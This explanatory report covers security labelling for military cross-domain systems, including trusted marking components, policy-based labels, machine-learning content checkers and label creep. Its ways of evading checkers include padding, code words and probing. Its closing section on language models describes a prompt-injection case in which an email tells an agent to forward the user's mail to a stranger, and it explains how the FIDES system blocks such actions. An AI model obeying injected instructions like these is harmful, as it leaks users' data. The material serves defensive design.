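Gjertsen's concept leaves older system-high command systems unchanged and adds a trusted marking component outside them. A person who wants to mark a document below SECRET has to use this component, which has its own terminal. In outline, the process works like this:

1. The secret network sends the document to the marking component.
2. The component displays the document on its own terminal.
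3. The person reads it and chooses a level.
4. The component signs the displayed document together with the label.
5. The signed document goes to the guard or back to the secret network for storage.

Gjertsen's requirement is "what you see is what you mark". The component must sign the same document that the screen shows, so nothing may alter the data between the terminal and the marking function.

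This prevents the attack in which malware showed an officer a canteen menu while submitting a war plan for her signature. Malware on the secret network could still send the war plan to the marking component, but the officer would see the plan on the trusted terminal before she signed.

The component guarantees which document she marks, but she can still choose the wrong level. She may also miss hidden content, so Gjertsen wanted strict rules on how people configure programs such as Word and PowerPoint. He thought this problem had probably received too little attention in existing systems too. A short plain-text message is much easier to mark reliably, although malware could still hide a few characters of a secret in the spacing between words.

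### Storing a marked object on an untrusted system

Once a document has a signed label, it can go back to the system-high network. Gjertsen calls such an object "self-protected" because any change to the document or the label invalidates the signature. The network's software therefore needs no special assurance to store it. Months later, the guard can check the signature and release the document without another review.

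This saves work when people send the same document many times. An officer could mark a map of supply depots once, store it on the secret network and send it to each new unit that arrives. If she adds a depot, the signature fails and she has to mark the map again.

A new document made by combining marked documents also needs its own label. In a single-level module, software can assign the label automatically. On a system-high network, a person has to use the trusted component again, even if every source already had a signed RESTRICTED label, because the software that combined them also had access to secret files.

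The guard must still decide whose labels to accept. Between NATO countries, this requires a shared certificate system and an agreed way to identify users and their privileges. Gjertsen suggests that a single domain could start with its own labels, certificates and guard. Other organisations could not interpret or verify the labels, but the domain would control what information leaves it, and this setup would be much simpler to run.

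### Multilevel systems, separation kernels and trusted platform modules

A certified multilevel system would make most of this machinery unnecessary, because it could label its own results reliably. Gjertsen considers this the ideal, but assumes that nobody will ever upgrade the older military systems to it because of the cost.

The expense comes largely from evaluation. An evaluator has to certify the whole information system, including the applications that run on the operating system. Gjertsen reports that methods for combining separate evaluations of the parts were not mature enough for practical use. The multilevel operating systems that existed were based on old technology, and their makers rarely updated them because of the cost.

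The scarcity is not due to a lack of research funding. *Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, reports that the US Department of Defense spent several billion dollars on research into such systems between about 1980 and 2005.

A separation kernel, the small core of the MILS architecture that FFI also planned to use for its guard, is a cheaper way to keep levels apart. Each of the concept's modules could run in its own partition of one computer instead of on separate computers joined by dedicated lines and diodes. One secure terminal could also serve all the modules, whereas separate single-level machines would each need a terminal or a trusted switch.

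Separation kernels grew out of aviation, where several programs share a processor and a fault in one must not disturb the others. Vendors had already certified most of these kernels under DO-178B, an aviation standard for software development. However, a safety certificate doesn't establish that a kernel can withstand someone trying to steal secrets.

The outlook for security certification had worsened by 2013. *Multiple independent levels of security (MILS)* (Gjertsen and Nordbotten, 2009) had found that only MILS products were designed for the highest assurance levels. Four years later, Gjertsen reported only one certified product, made by Green Hills for computers with PowerPC processors. The other evaluations had ended after the NSA changed its policy so that the US would perform high-assurance evaluations only on complete systems, not on components such as a kernel.

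A certified kernel would keep other programs from interfering with the marking component, but evaluators would still have to check that the component displays and signs the right document. Gjertsen recommends running the component directly on the kernel, without a large operating system such as Windows or Linux, which would leave evaluators much less code to examine.

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a chip that stores keys, performs cryptographic operations and provides evidence about the software on a computer. It can help detect whether somebody has replaced the marking software, but it can't detect a mistake that was there from the start. Gjertsen knew of at least one TPM chip with an EAL4 evaluation, but of none evaluated to the higher levels that classified information may require. He thought a TPM might be good enough to protect the marking software in a single-level module, where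 an error has less serious consequences.

### What has changed since 2013

Products for trusted labelling are now on the market. Army Recognition's *INFODAS SDoT Labelling Service receives SECRET approval for NATO compliant data classification* described one in 2020. Users can label documents in Outlook, Word or Excel, or on a separate hardened laptop, and the service logs every change to a label. NATO's catalogue lists a later version.

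The hardened laptop resembles Gjertsen's dedicated terminal. Labelling from within Word is more convenient, but it brings back the problem Gjertsen was trying to avoid, because if malware controls Word and the labelling service accepts whatever Word submits, the user may see one document and label another. A buyer would need to know which component displays the document and whether the same component sends it for signing.

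Airbus (2025) advertises the same service with labelling "directly from the usual working interface" and an open programming interface for any type of data. A single-level module could use the programming interface to request labels automatically. The system's designers would still have to ensure that the module holds only one level, because the product does not guarantee it.

NATO's communications and information agency (NCI Agency) also plans to buy an off-the-shelf tool for labelling informal email and Microsoft Office documents, according to its *Data Centric Security Milestone 1*. The project includes independent testing of the tool's security. The main adaptation is an interface that lets different services attach labels in the same way, so the plan improves compatibility more than it changes how people choose a security level.

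Some techniques from multilevel systems have spread much further. Major operating systems such as Android and iOS now include mandatory access control, in which the system enforces rules that ordinary users and programs cannot override. This can keep one phone app from reading another's files, but it does not make the phone a certified system that can label secret and restricted documents correctly.

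Operating systems have also limited the assurance that security products can offer. In their 2015 survey of guards, filters and labelling products, Nordbotten and colleagues found that most used operating systems evaluated at EAL4, which indicated that the products could not be certified at a higher level. A marking component on such a system has the same limit, however carefully its developers write it.

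People still assigned most labels. The University of Oslo's announcement of Kyrre Wahl Kongsgård's doctoral defence (2017) described existing systems in which users had to set each file's security level by hand before transferring it. These systems relied on users to be honest and always choose the correct level.

### Letting a policy combine several kinds of evidence

In Gjertsen's concept, data gets the level of its module, and only a person can choose a lower one. *Policy-based labelling* (Kongsgård, Nordbotten and Fauskanger, 2015) proposes a more flexible framework in which software combines several kinds of evidence.

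The framework adapts attribute-based access control. In ordinary use, that method compares facts about a user, a file and the circumstances with a set of rules, and decides whether the user may open the file. In the labelling framework, the rules determine the file's label. They can draw on four kinds of input:

- **Content:** what an inspection of the data finds.
- **User or application input:** the label that a person or program proposes.
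- **Information flow:** which data entered the system or program that produced the file.
- **Context:** the circumstances, such as the author's role or the intended recipient.

The paper's keywords include XACML, a standard language for access rules. XACML separates the component that makes a decision from the one that requests it and carries it out. A labelling system could similarly use a decision engine to evaluate the evidence and a second component to attach and sign the label.

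The inputs can disagree. In this invented example, a logistics officer on a secret network writes a fuel request for a unit on a restricted network:

| Input | Evidence | Level it supports |
|---|---|---|
| User | she proposes RESTRICTED | RESTRICTED |
| Content | the text contains no known secret terms | RESTRICTED |
| Context | her job includes fuel requests, and the recipient supplies fuel | RESTRICTED |
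| Information flow | she had a SECRET operation plan open while writing | SECRET |

She requests fuel for forty vehicles at a certain bridge on Thursday. She took the place and date from the plan, so the request reveals where and when the operation will begin, and its correct label is SECRET.

If the policy followed the majority, it would label the request RESTRICTED and the guard would release it. A stricter policy could take the highest level that any input supports:

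label = max(user, content, context, information flow) = SECRET.

The strict policy labels the fuel request correctly. But if the officer then orders heating oil for the barracks while the plan is still open, all four inputs are the same, so the policy labels this harmless order SECRET too. No rule that uses only these four inputs can give the two requests different labels.

A third policy could send any disagreement to the trusted marking component, where a person compares the text with the plan.

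| Policy | Fuel at the bridge | Heating oil |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | released, revealing the operation | released |
| Take the highest level | blocked | blocked unnecessarily |
| Ask a person when inputs disagree | the person should block it | the person can release it |

Under the third policy, people review only the doubtful cases, and software can label the rest. The policy still depends on the engine detecting the disagreement. In this example, only the information-flow record indicates SECRET. If malware deleted the entry about the plan, all four inputs would support RESTRICTED and nobody would review the request. A component that the officer's ordinary software can't alter must therefore keep the record.

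The record also has to cover more than the files open as she writes, or it would miss a plan she closed five minutes earlier. But if it listed everything available on a system-high network, it would indicate SECRET for every document.

A controlled environment can reduce the number of files that a document must be checked against. *Data loss prevention based on text classification in controlled environments* (Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that monitors the documents entering an environment and uses them to judge the sensitivity of documents created there. The method improved the detection of misclassified documents whose text had been changed in more complex ways. The fuel request could be checked against the plan and the few other files in its environment instead of everything on the secret network.

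Engelstad (2015) warned in *Security Challenges with Cross-Domain Information Exchange* of the risks of replacing the rigid Bell-LaPadula rules with decisions based on complex metadata. Security then depends on the tools that create and process the metadata as well as on the guard. With policy-based labelling, those tools include the content checker, the flow monitor and the decision engine. A mistake in any of them could lower a label, and the guard would accept the lowered label if its signature was valid.

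Gjertsen's marking component is easier to evaluate because it only has to display a document, accept a person's choice and sign the result. An operator could limit the damage from a faulty decision engine by letting it raise labels but not lower them. Every document on a secret network would then stay SECRET until somebody reviewed it, which would remove most of the labour savings.

### Less marking, but a different system

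Single-level modules save the most work when many objects have the same level. Suppose a headquarters sends 1,000 objects a day to a restricted network, and a person needs two minutes to mark each one. Marking them all takes about 33 hours of work a day. If 900 are position reports that a restricted module can label automatically, people mark only the other 100, which takes a little over three hours.

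In return, the headquarters must separate the position reports from secret data before the reports reach the system-high network, control every connection to the new module, and have the component that verifies the marks evaluated. Gjertsen thought this was feasible with available technology at an acceptable cost, but only if the armed forces also changed how they worked.

Existing command systems grew largely by automating established procedures, and they combine information from many security levels in one place. A planner may need to see soldiers, vehicles and secret drones on the same map. If each module showed only one level, she would have to combine the information herself. Gjertsen expected that designing a flexible system from single-level modules would be very difficult and require a complete redesign.

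A headquarters can adopt his concept gradually, since the old system can run beside the new modules. It could first move the position reports to a single-level module and leave planning documents on the system-high network. The gains shrink as the headquarters moves on to data that is less uniform or that people use together with secret information.

Keeping every decision manual also has drawbacks. NATO wanted a network in which people at every level could get information quickly, and Gjertsen recognised that manual marking works against that aim. Hammer and colleagues also found that defence networks accumulate more unlabelled data each year, so the same number of people would have more to label.

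Some users don't need to transfer data between domains. Nordbotten and colleagues describe access solutions that let a person view several domains from one machine. These solutions do not require labels, and they limit how much information moves between the domains. With many users, they seem to need a centralised design. An access solution would suit an officer who only needs to view a secret map and a restricted map, but the soldiers' equipment on the restricted network would still need to receive position reports through a guard.

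## Can software catch a wrong label by reading the content?

A content checker is software that examines the data itself for signs that its label is wrong. If an officer marks a secret paragraph RESTRICTED, the label's signature will be valid and its format correct, but a content checker might detect the error from the paragraph's subject.

### Dirty word lists

The older kind of checker uses a "dirty word" list of words and phrases that should not leave the network, such as code names. The guard searches each outgoing object for these terms. If it finds one, it blocks the object and may hold it for a person to inspect. People usually write these lists by hand and keep them simple, according to Engelstad, Hammer and colleagues (2015) in *Advanced Classification Lists (Dirty Word Lists) for Automatic Security Classification*.

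*Security classification using automated learning (SCALE)*, a Canadian defence report by Brown and Charlebois (2010), reviewed five guards on a US list of approved products. All five supported some form of dirty word search. Boeing's HardwareWall could also search for patterns that describe a whole class of text, such as any network address. The guards' content checks otherwise differed little, because their makers kept the checks basic to maintain high assurance.

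A word list makes two kinds of error. Suppose a secret plan to seize a bridge has the code name HERON, and the operator of a guard adds that word to the list. Four messages arrive, all labelled RESTRICTED:

| Message | Is it secret? | What the guard does |
|---|---|---|
| "HERON starts on Thursday" | yes | blocks it correctly |
| "We take the bridge on Thursday" | yes | misses it |
| "A heron is nesting behind the canteen" | no | raises a false alarm |
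| "The canteen opens at seven" | no | releases it correctly |

The operator could add "bridge" to catch the second message, but the guard would also block every notice about road repairs. Somebody also has to think of each word before it appears in a message. The list needs protection too, since a thief could use a list of code names to learn what to look for.

### Learning the words from labelled documents

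Machine learning can identify the words that distinguish sensitive documents from others, so nobody has to list them. The software finds these words by comparing documents that people have already labelled.

Brown and Charlebois believed theirs was the first published test of how accurately software can judge a document's security level from its content. They used 686 documents from the Digital National Security Archive, which holds declassified US foreign-policy documents that often still show their original markings. The documents they used came from three collections, on Afghanistan, China and the Philippines. In each collection, half of these documents were originally unclassified. The researchers treated the other half, which had been confidential, secret or top secret, as a single class. Random guessing would therefore have been right half the time.

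The software read only the abstract of each document and ignored the order of the words. In the basic set-up, it gave each word this weight:

weight = (occurrences in the document) × log(documents in the collection ÷ documents containing the word)

Suppose a word occurs three times in one of the 248 Afghanistan abstracts. If 31 of the abstracts contain it, its weight (with logarithms to base 2) is 3 × log 8 = 9. If 124 contain it, the weight is 3 × log 2 = 3. If all 248 contain it, the weight is zero. The formula favours words that are frequent in one document but rare in the others.

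The researchers tried three common classifiers, programs that sort items into classes. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a document the majority label among the five labelled documents most similar to it. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. The researchers trained each classifier on nine tenths of a collection and tested it on the remaining tenth, rotating the parts until every document had been used for testing.

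In the first experiment, overall accuracy ranged from 74% to 82%. The results for naive Bayes show how much this figure can hide:

| Collection | Classified documents missed | Unclassified documents flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 1980–1988 | 12.9% | 25.0% | 81.0% |
| China, 1990–1999 | 17.0% | 17.6% | 82.4% |
| Philippines, 1973–1981 | 6.9% | 35.1% | 79.0% |

The China classifier has the best overall accuracy but misses more than twice as many classified documents as the Philippines one. A guard's operator would care most about the misses, because they are potential leaks. The operator can reduce them by lowering the threshold of evidence for flagging a document, but this causes more false alarms. Brown and Charlebois did not adjust the threshold and aimed for the best overall accuracy.

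Most refinements made little difference. Treating sequences of up to five words as units did not consistently improve the results, and reducing words to their roots made them worse in five of nine cases. Choosing the most informative words did help the support vector machine, which reached 84% on the Philippines collection.

Keeping only the most informative 10% of words reduced the classifiers' accuracy by less than 5%. Engelstad and colleagues cut the vocabulary much further, to produce a learned list short enough for a person to read and correct. They were concerned that some of the most effective techniques, including support vector machines and neural networks, give no explanation for their decisions. With a short list, an operator can at least see that "heron" triggered the alarm and consider whether it should have.

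### Topic is not the same as sensitivity

In the Afghanistan collection, "refugee" separated classified from unclassified documents better than any other word. The word is a good clue to a document's topic, but one about refugees can be a public statement or a secret assessment of a camp.

Brown and Charlebois found that their classifiers were highly sensitive to changes in topic and security policy. A classifier trained on papers about one country may therefore do badly on papers about another, and one trained on last year's decisions may be wrong after a new classification guide comes out. The method also needs enough correctly labelled documents on the right subject. The researchers treated the archive's original markings as correct, although they thought some probably were not.

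McDonald (2019), in a doctoral thesis on reviewing government records before release, explains why a document's topic is an unreliable guide to its sensitivity. Sensitivity usually depends on what a document says and about whom, and a reviewer may have to judge what would happen if the public saw it. For example, "The minister met the ambassador" could be public information or a secret, depending on who they are and whether anyone has announced the meeting.

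Five years after the Canadian report, a Norwegian team, Hammer and colleagues, analysed classification by topic and called their results promising. They presented machine learning as a tool to help people choose a label.

### A test on NATO's own documents

NATO's communications and information agency tried the method on its own archive. For *Devil in the details* (2017), Richter and Wrona had access to more than 30,000 declassified documents with their original markings. They wanted to help the staff of a planned clearing house review documents before transfer between networks.

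The researchers took equal numbers of confidential, secret and top secret documents, so guessing would have been right a third of the time. Their software extracted about ten keywords from each document and trained on 70% of the sample. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, was the best of the four types of classifier they compared, and labelled close to 80% of the test documents correctly. A commercial product had reached about the same figure in an earlier NATO study.

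The sample had no unclassified documents, so the result doesn't show how well the software could tell a secret document from an unclassified one. That is the more important distinction for a guard on the edge of an unclassified network.

Richter and Wrona also scored how serious the errors were. An error of one level gets one point and an error of two levels gets two, with separate totals for labels that are too high and too low. For example, labelling a top secret document confidential adds two points to the "too low" total. They stress that these weights are arbitrary and that specialists would have to decide how serious each mistake really is.

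The documents were scans, and the software that turned them into text had introduced many errors. Oddly, when the researchers cleaned up the text, accuracy fell from nearly 80% to about 70%. They suspected that the cleaning had damaged useful keywords. Another possibility is that the scanning errors themselves helped indicate a document's classification, for instance because top secret papers came from a different typewriter or office, but such a clue would be useless on new documents.

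Old markings left in the text can inflate accuracy in a similar way, because a classifier can score well just by finding the words "top secret". The earlier NATO study checked for this and found that its classifier did not depend on such words. Anyone who tests a classifier on marked documents needs to run the same check, since a mislabelled document will probably not contain the correct marking.

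### Letting the software say "unsure"

A classifier can also produce a confidence score. With naive Bayes, the score is the estimated probability that the document is classified. With the nearest-neighbour method, it is the share of the five neighbours that have the predicted label.

Brown and Charlebois let their software leave difficult documents unlabelled, and accuracy on the rest rose above 90%. Richter and Wrona proposed the same division of labour for the clearing house, with the software suggesting a label and a confidence level, and the staff concentrating on the doubtful cases. They suggested choosing a confidence threshold above which one could be 99% sure that accuracy was at least 95%. They did not set the threshold, because each type of classifier calculates its confidence differently and someone would first have to study the chosen one in depth.

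Software may wrongly classify a text about a new operation as harmless, with high confidence, if the text uses none of the words that the classifier associates with secrets. Richter and Wrona concluded that the software was useful as support for human reviewers but not accurate enough to work alone.

### Comparing a text with what came in

A general classifier has to compare a text with all of its training data. Kongsgård and colleagues use controlled environments to limit the comparison to documents that have entered the author's part of the network. Their 2017 paper showed that this was useful on a real collection of classified and unclassified documents.

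Suppose a planning cell of six officers has imported 40 documents, including the secret plan for the bridge. One of the officers writes a message labelled RESTRICTED. A checker could work like this:

1. It looks up the 40 documents in the record of imports, together with their labels.
2. It searches them for passages that resemble the new message.
3. It finds that the plan mentions the same bridge and the same Thursday.
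4. It raises an alarm, because the plan's label is higher than the message's.

"Bridge" and "Thursday" are ordinary words, so a classifier trained on the whole network would probably not flag them. They are significant only when compared with the plan. A road repair notice from an office that never received the plan would pass, so the record can reduce false alarms as well as misses.

In their 2016 paper, Kongsgård and colleagues consider changes of wording such as summarising a document, rewriting it or pasting parts of it into a new one. Such changes take little effort. The paper's notes mention Spin Rewriter, which rewords text automatically, and Google's translation service.

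The record cannot help with a secret it does not contain. If an officer hears the date of the attack in a meeting and types it into a message, the software has no imported document to compare it with. The comparison also fails if the plan came in with too low a label.

### What a language model might add

These experiments all predate today's large language models. Their classifiers counted words or keywords, whereas a language model can process a whole passage together with the relevant part of the classification guide. In principle, it could detect that "we take the bridge on Thursday" reveals the date of an operation, even though no single word in the message is sensitive.

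Vendors sell products that use AI in this way. infodas, which makes the SDoT labelling service, describes a classifier that trains on a small amount of classified data and then suggests a level, such as Restricted, for similar documents. The label would then allow the document to go through a guard. This is riskier than using software to check a label that a person has chosen. When a checker wrongly passes a document, the author's judgement may still have been right, but if the software proposes the label and a busy author accepts it, there may be no independent judgement.

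A language model would still lack facts missing from its input, such as that the ministers' meeting is unannounced. It also responds to instructions in text, so a sentence in a document could lead it to treat the contents as harmless. An operator would need to measure its misses and false alarms on the organisation's own documents, including some deliberately rewritten to mislead it.

### Writing a text to pass the checker

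An insider or malware can choose words that the checker will accept. Kongsgård and colleagues warned in 2017 that simple implementations of learned checkers are vulnerable to manipulation. Engelstad examined integrity attacks and guessing attacks on guards that depend on automatic labelling tools.

Naive Bayes makes it easy to see how manipulation can work. For each word, the classifier has learned how much more often it occurs in classified documents than in unclassified ones, and it multiplies these ratios. In this invented example, both classes are equally likely at the start:

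| Words in the message | Ratio for each word | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| bridge | 5 | 5 |
| vehicles | 4 | 20 |
| Thursday | 2 | 40 |
| canteen, menu, soup, salad, coffee, dessert | ½ | 40 ÷ 64 = 0.625 |

After the first three words, the odds are 40 to 1 that the message is classified, a probability of about 98%. The attacker then adds a line about lunch. Its six harmless words lower the probability to 38%, so the checker passes the message, which still mentions the bridge, the vehicles and the day.

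A checker can score each sentence separately and act on the highest score, so that surrounding harmless text can't dilute the score of a sensitive sentence. An attacker might then replace the telling words with synonyms or a private code. If "the wedding" stands for a planned attack, the checker will find nothing sensitive in "The wedding is on Thursday". Malware can also encrypt the text, so a guard should block anything that its checker can't read.

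An attacker who doesn't know the word ratios can discover them by sending a message, seeing whether the guard stops it, changing one word and trying again. The operator can make this harder by limiting attempts, hiding the reason for a rejection from the sender and alerting a person when somebody submits many similar messages. But honest authors need to know why the guard stopped their work. A reviewer can look at the case and tell them, which is slower but doesn't give malware an instant answer.

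If the checker learns from labelled documents on the network, an insider can also corrupt its training data by labelling a few secret documents RESTRICTED and waiting for the next training run. Training only on documents that a second person has reviewed would prevent much of this, but it would leave the software fewer examples to learn from.

The record of imports offers some protection against padding if the checker compares passage by passage, because adding a line about lunch doesn't change how closely another line matches the secret plan. The record offers less protection against a private code, which may share no words with the plan.

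### Most alarms are false

Even a much better checker than those in the experiments would raise mostly false alarms, because wrong labels are rare among the objects it inspects. Suppose 10,000 objects reach a guard with labels that permit release, and 100 of them should have a higher label. The checker catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- It stops 90 mislabelled objects and misses 10.
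- It raises 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false alarms.
- It raises 585 alarms in total, of which 90 ÷ 585, or about 15%, are real.

If only 10 objects were mislabelled, the same checker would catch 9 and still raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

The published error rates are worse than those in the example. Here is what would happen if the naive Bayes classifiers from the Canadian tests made errors at the same rates on the 10,000 objects:

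| Checker | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| China classifier | 83 | 17 | 1,742 | 4.5% |
| Afghanistan classifier | 87 | 13 | 2,475 | 3.4% |
| Philippines classifier | 93 | 7 | 3,475 | 2.6% |

The rates come from abstracts of old diplomatic papers, so they indicate only the scale of the problem. Even with an overall accuracy of about 80%, a reviewer may have to look at nearly 40 objects to find one that is mislabelled.

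Reviewing the alarms may still be worthwhile. At two minutes each, 585 alarms take about 20 hours to review, whereas reading all 10,000 objects would take 333 hours. With the Philippines classifier, the reviews would take 119 hours. But a reviewer who has just dismissed 30 false alarms in a row may also dismiss a real one.

### When to block, ask a person or only log

The right response depends on how often the alarm is wrong and on what a leak would cost.

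Blocking without review suits evidence that rarely has an innocent explanation, such as the marking "SECRET" in the body of a document labelled RESTRICTED, or a full page copied from a secret plan. It also suits clear rules. If a policy classifies all network addresses, as in Brown and Charlebois's example, a simple pattern search can enforce it. The sender should be able to appeal, since even these checks will sometimes be wrong.

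A person should usually review a learned classifier's alarm, because the alarm on its own is more likely to be false than true. The guard holds the object until the reviewer decides. The checker can speed up that decision by showing which sentence caused the alarm and which imported document that sentence resembles. The reviewer should not be the author, who has already judged the label to be correct.

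Logging alone is appropriate when an operator is testing a new checker and doesn't yet know its error rates, or when a leak would do little harm. Reviewers can also find patterns in the log, such as one account that sends dozens of messages just below the alarm threshold. But the data has left the network by the time anyone reads the log, so logging is a poor response when the operator can't get the data back.

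The checker can run outside the guard. Brown and Charlebois recommend a separate module that passes its result to the guard in a format the guard accepts, because a major change to a certified guard would mean recertifying it. If the guard uses the result only to block objects, a fault in the module can't release anything that the label alone would have blocked.

When the checker raises no alarm, the label is somewhat more likely to be right. In the example, 9,415 objects pass without an alarm and 10 of them are mislabelled, about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 100 before the check. This improvement applies only to mistakes like those used to measure the 90% catch rate. If authors routinely give a certain kind of fact too low a label, a checker trained on their documents will tend to make the same mistake.

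The improvement disappears when someone writes the text to get past the checker. If all 100 mislabelled objects came from an attacker who had first tested them against the checker, it would still raise 495 false alarms but catch none of the 100. About 1 in 95 of the objects that passed would then be mislabelled, a slightly higher share than before the check.

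## What label should data carry after a program or an AI model has transformed it?

Under the strict rule, called propagation, a system gives each output the combined label of everything that influenced it. Once a program has read a secret file, the program and everything it writes afterwards count as secret. *CamFlow* (Pasquier, Singh and colleagues, 2015) traces this kind of tracking to a model that Denning published in 1976.

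### Label creep

In a floating-label system, each running program has a current label that rises whenever the program reads something more sensitive. Suppose a program prepares the daily notices at a headquarters in four steps:

| Step | Label of the file it reads | Program's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the weather forecast | UNCLASSIFIED | UNCLASSIFIED |
| 2. Read the list of fuel stocks | RESTRICTED | RESTRICTED |
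| 3. Read the operation plan | SECRET | SECRET |
| 4. Write the canteen's opening hours to a new file | none | SECRET |

The new file gets the label SECRET, although the opening hours have nothing to do with the plan. The next morning, another program reads the opening hours first, so it and every file it writes are also labeled SECRET. No step ever lowers a label, so after a few weeks nearly every file on the system is SECRET, a problem called label creep.

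*A Labelling System for Derived Data Control*, by Scalavino, Gowadia and Lupu, notes that strict systems treat everything a program writes as a reversible transformation of everything it has read. Under this assumption, if a program has read an operation plan, a reader could reconstruct the plan from anything the program then writes, even a canteen's opening hours.

A system that tracked only copied text would miss some leaks, because a program can reveal a secret without copying any of it. For example, a program could set a canteen's opening time to seven if a secret plan mentions a certain bridge and to eight if it does not. Anyone who knows the code can then tell from the opening time whether the plan mentions the bridge. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of a program that leaks a secret without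 writing anything. It runs forever if a secret text matches a certain phrase and stops otherwise, so anyone who can see whether it stops learns whether the text matches. Non-interference rules out such leaks by requiring that public results do not depend on secret inputs.

LIO, a floating-label system that Stefan and colleagues built for the programming language Haskell, offers two ways to slow the creep. A program can carry a secret value in a sealed container with its own label, and the program's current label rises only if it opens the container. A programmer can also set a ceiling, called a clearance, before the program runs. If the notices program had a ceiling of RESTRICTED, it could not read the plan, and its output could never be labeled higher than RESTRICTED. The ceiling does in software what Gjertsen's single-level modules do with separate machines or partitions.

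Error messages need labels too, because a program may fail only when a secret has a certain value. LIO gives each error the label the program had when the error occurred.

### A separate label for the content

The Compartmented Mode Workstation, a design for computers that handle intelligence, puts two labels on each object. The sensitivity label governs access. The information label describes what the object actually contains and plays no part in access decisions. John Woodward of the research organisation MITRE prepared its labelling document for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Oracle.

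An empty file starts with the lowest information label. When a user merges data from two sources, the workstation combines their information labels, and Oracle explains that the higher classification wins. Suppose an officer is working in a SECRET session:

| What she does | Sensitivity label | Information label |
|---|---|---|
| creates an empty file | SECRET | UNCLASSIFIED |
| pastes in the canteen menu | SECRET | UNCLASSIFIED |
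| pastes in a confidential paragraph | SECRET | CONFIDENTIAL |

Only people with a SECRET clearance can ever open the file, so a mistake in the information label does not by itself let anyone else in. The information label helps a reviewer decide whether to release the file, because it indicates that the file probably contains nothing above CONFIDENTIAL. The label is less reliable as the sole basis for a guard's decision, because if the officer types a secret from memory, the workstation has no source label to combine and leaves the information label unchanged.

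Sun Microsystems dropped information labels from its Trusted Solaris operating system in version 7. According to documentation from Oracle, which later bought Sun, each object still had room for an information label, but the system fixed its value at the lowest level and ignored attempts to change it. Printed pages showed the sensitivity label instead, so a canteen menu printed from a SECRET session would be marked SECRET. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris 8 Release Notes* report that, in the next version, the file that defined a site's labels still failed its syntax check if it had no section on information labels. As a workaround, they suggest copying the section on sensitivity labels and renaming the copy.

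Oracle's account of the change does not explain why Sun made it. One plausible reason is that information labels have the same weakness as floating labels. When a program reads several files and writes a new one, the workstation cannot determine which of them the output draws on. If it labels the output as though it drew on all of them, the information label creeps up too. If it relies on the program to report which files it used, somebody has to evaluate the program.

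### Lowering a label after a stated transformation

The usual remedy for label creep is declassification, in which an authorised component lowers a label after a particular transformation has removed the sensitive information. In Pasquier and colleagues' system, a label is a set of tags, and a component needs a specific privilege to remove a tag. For example, a component with the right privilege could anonymise medical records and then remove a tag so that researchers may use them. The managers who set up ordinary programs normally give them no such privileges, so evaluators can concentrate on the few components that have them.

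Scalavino and colleagues attach labels to the transformations themselves. In their example, the police and the Red Cross share data after an accident, including victims' medical records and a video of the scene. Four transformations produce results of different sensitivity:

- Counting the victims gives a casualty figure that the police can give to the media.
- Blurring the video hides faces, so more people may see it.
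- Matching victims to hospitals produces a list that is still sensitive.
- Analysing symptoms for signs of a chemical leak produces a highly confidential warning.

Strict propagation would give the casualty figure the same protection as the medical records, which is too much. It might also protect the chemical warning too little, because the warning could cause a panic that no single medical record would. The method of Scalavino and colleagues can raise a label as well as lower it. It requires that the input and the transformation reveal how much sensitive information reaches the output, and that all the organisations sharing the data know the permitted transformations in advance.

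A numerical summary shows how much work that deduction can take. Suppose 40 army units each file a SECRET report on how many of their vehicles are out of action. A component adds up the numbers, gets 312, and labels the total RESTRICTED so that a supply depot can order spare parts. Before anyone relies on the lower label, somebody has to show that:

1. **The total really is RESTRICTED.** The classification guide has to allow it. A total can be more sensitive than any one report, because it may reveal the condition of the whole force.
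2. **The component only adds.** If it also writes a comment or a list of units into the output, the argument about totals no longer applies.
3. **The total does not expose a single unit.** If another total covers 39 of the units and comes to 305, the missing unit has seven vehicles out of action. The rule therefore has to cover the whole series of releases, for instance by fixing which units each total includes.
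4. **Nobody untrusted can steer the result.** Malware that can alter the reports, or choose which ones to add, can make the total any number it likes.

The last condition matters because a number can encode other information. A total between 0 and 999 can carry about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). Malware that controlled the total could send out a 256-bit encryption key in 26 releases, and each would look like a count of broken vehicles. A content checker would help little, because a total such as "312" contains no sensitive words.

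### Why a language model's answer takes the label of its whole context

A language model's answer may depend on any part of its context, which is all the text it receives, including instructions, earlier messages and documents. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) therefore give each answer the combined label of the whole context, though they acknowledge that this may be more restrictive than necessary. They also describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the messages that influenced an answer and generates a new answer from those messages alone. The new answer is about as useful as the original and can have a less restrictive label.

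FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, controls AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. It labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. The source matters because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or message. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her recent emails and send the summary to her manager, but one of the emails contains an instruction to forward her top email to a stranger. Once the agent has read that email, its context is untrusted, and FIDES blocks consequential actions such as sending email to an outside address. A separate rule allows data to be sent only to recipients who may read it. Ordinary software outside the model enforces both rules before each tool use, so a manipulated model cannot override them.

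Label creep affects agents badly. Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, to compare a simple agent with FIDES. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4o. These are the percentages of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | Simple agent, rules off | Simple agent, rules on | FIDES, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
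| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Enforcing the rules on the simple agent cut its average across the four settings from 84% to 42%. Once the agent read one untrusted email, its whole context became untrusted and the rules blocked many tools. Travel was the exception because many of its tasks use tools that the rules allow even in an untrusted context.

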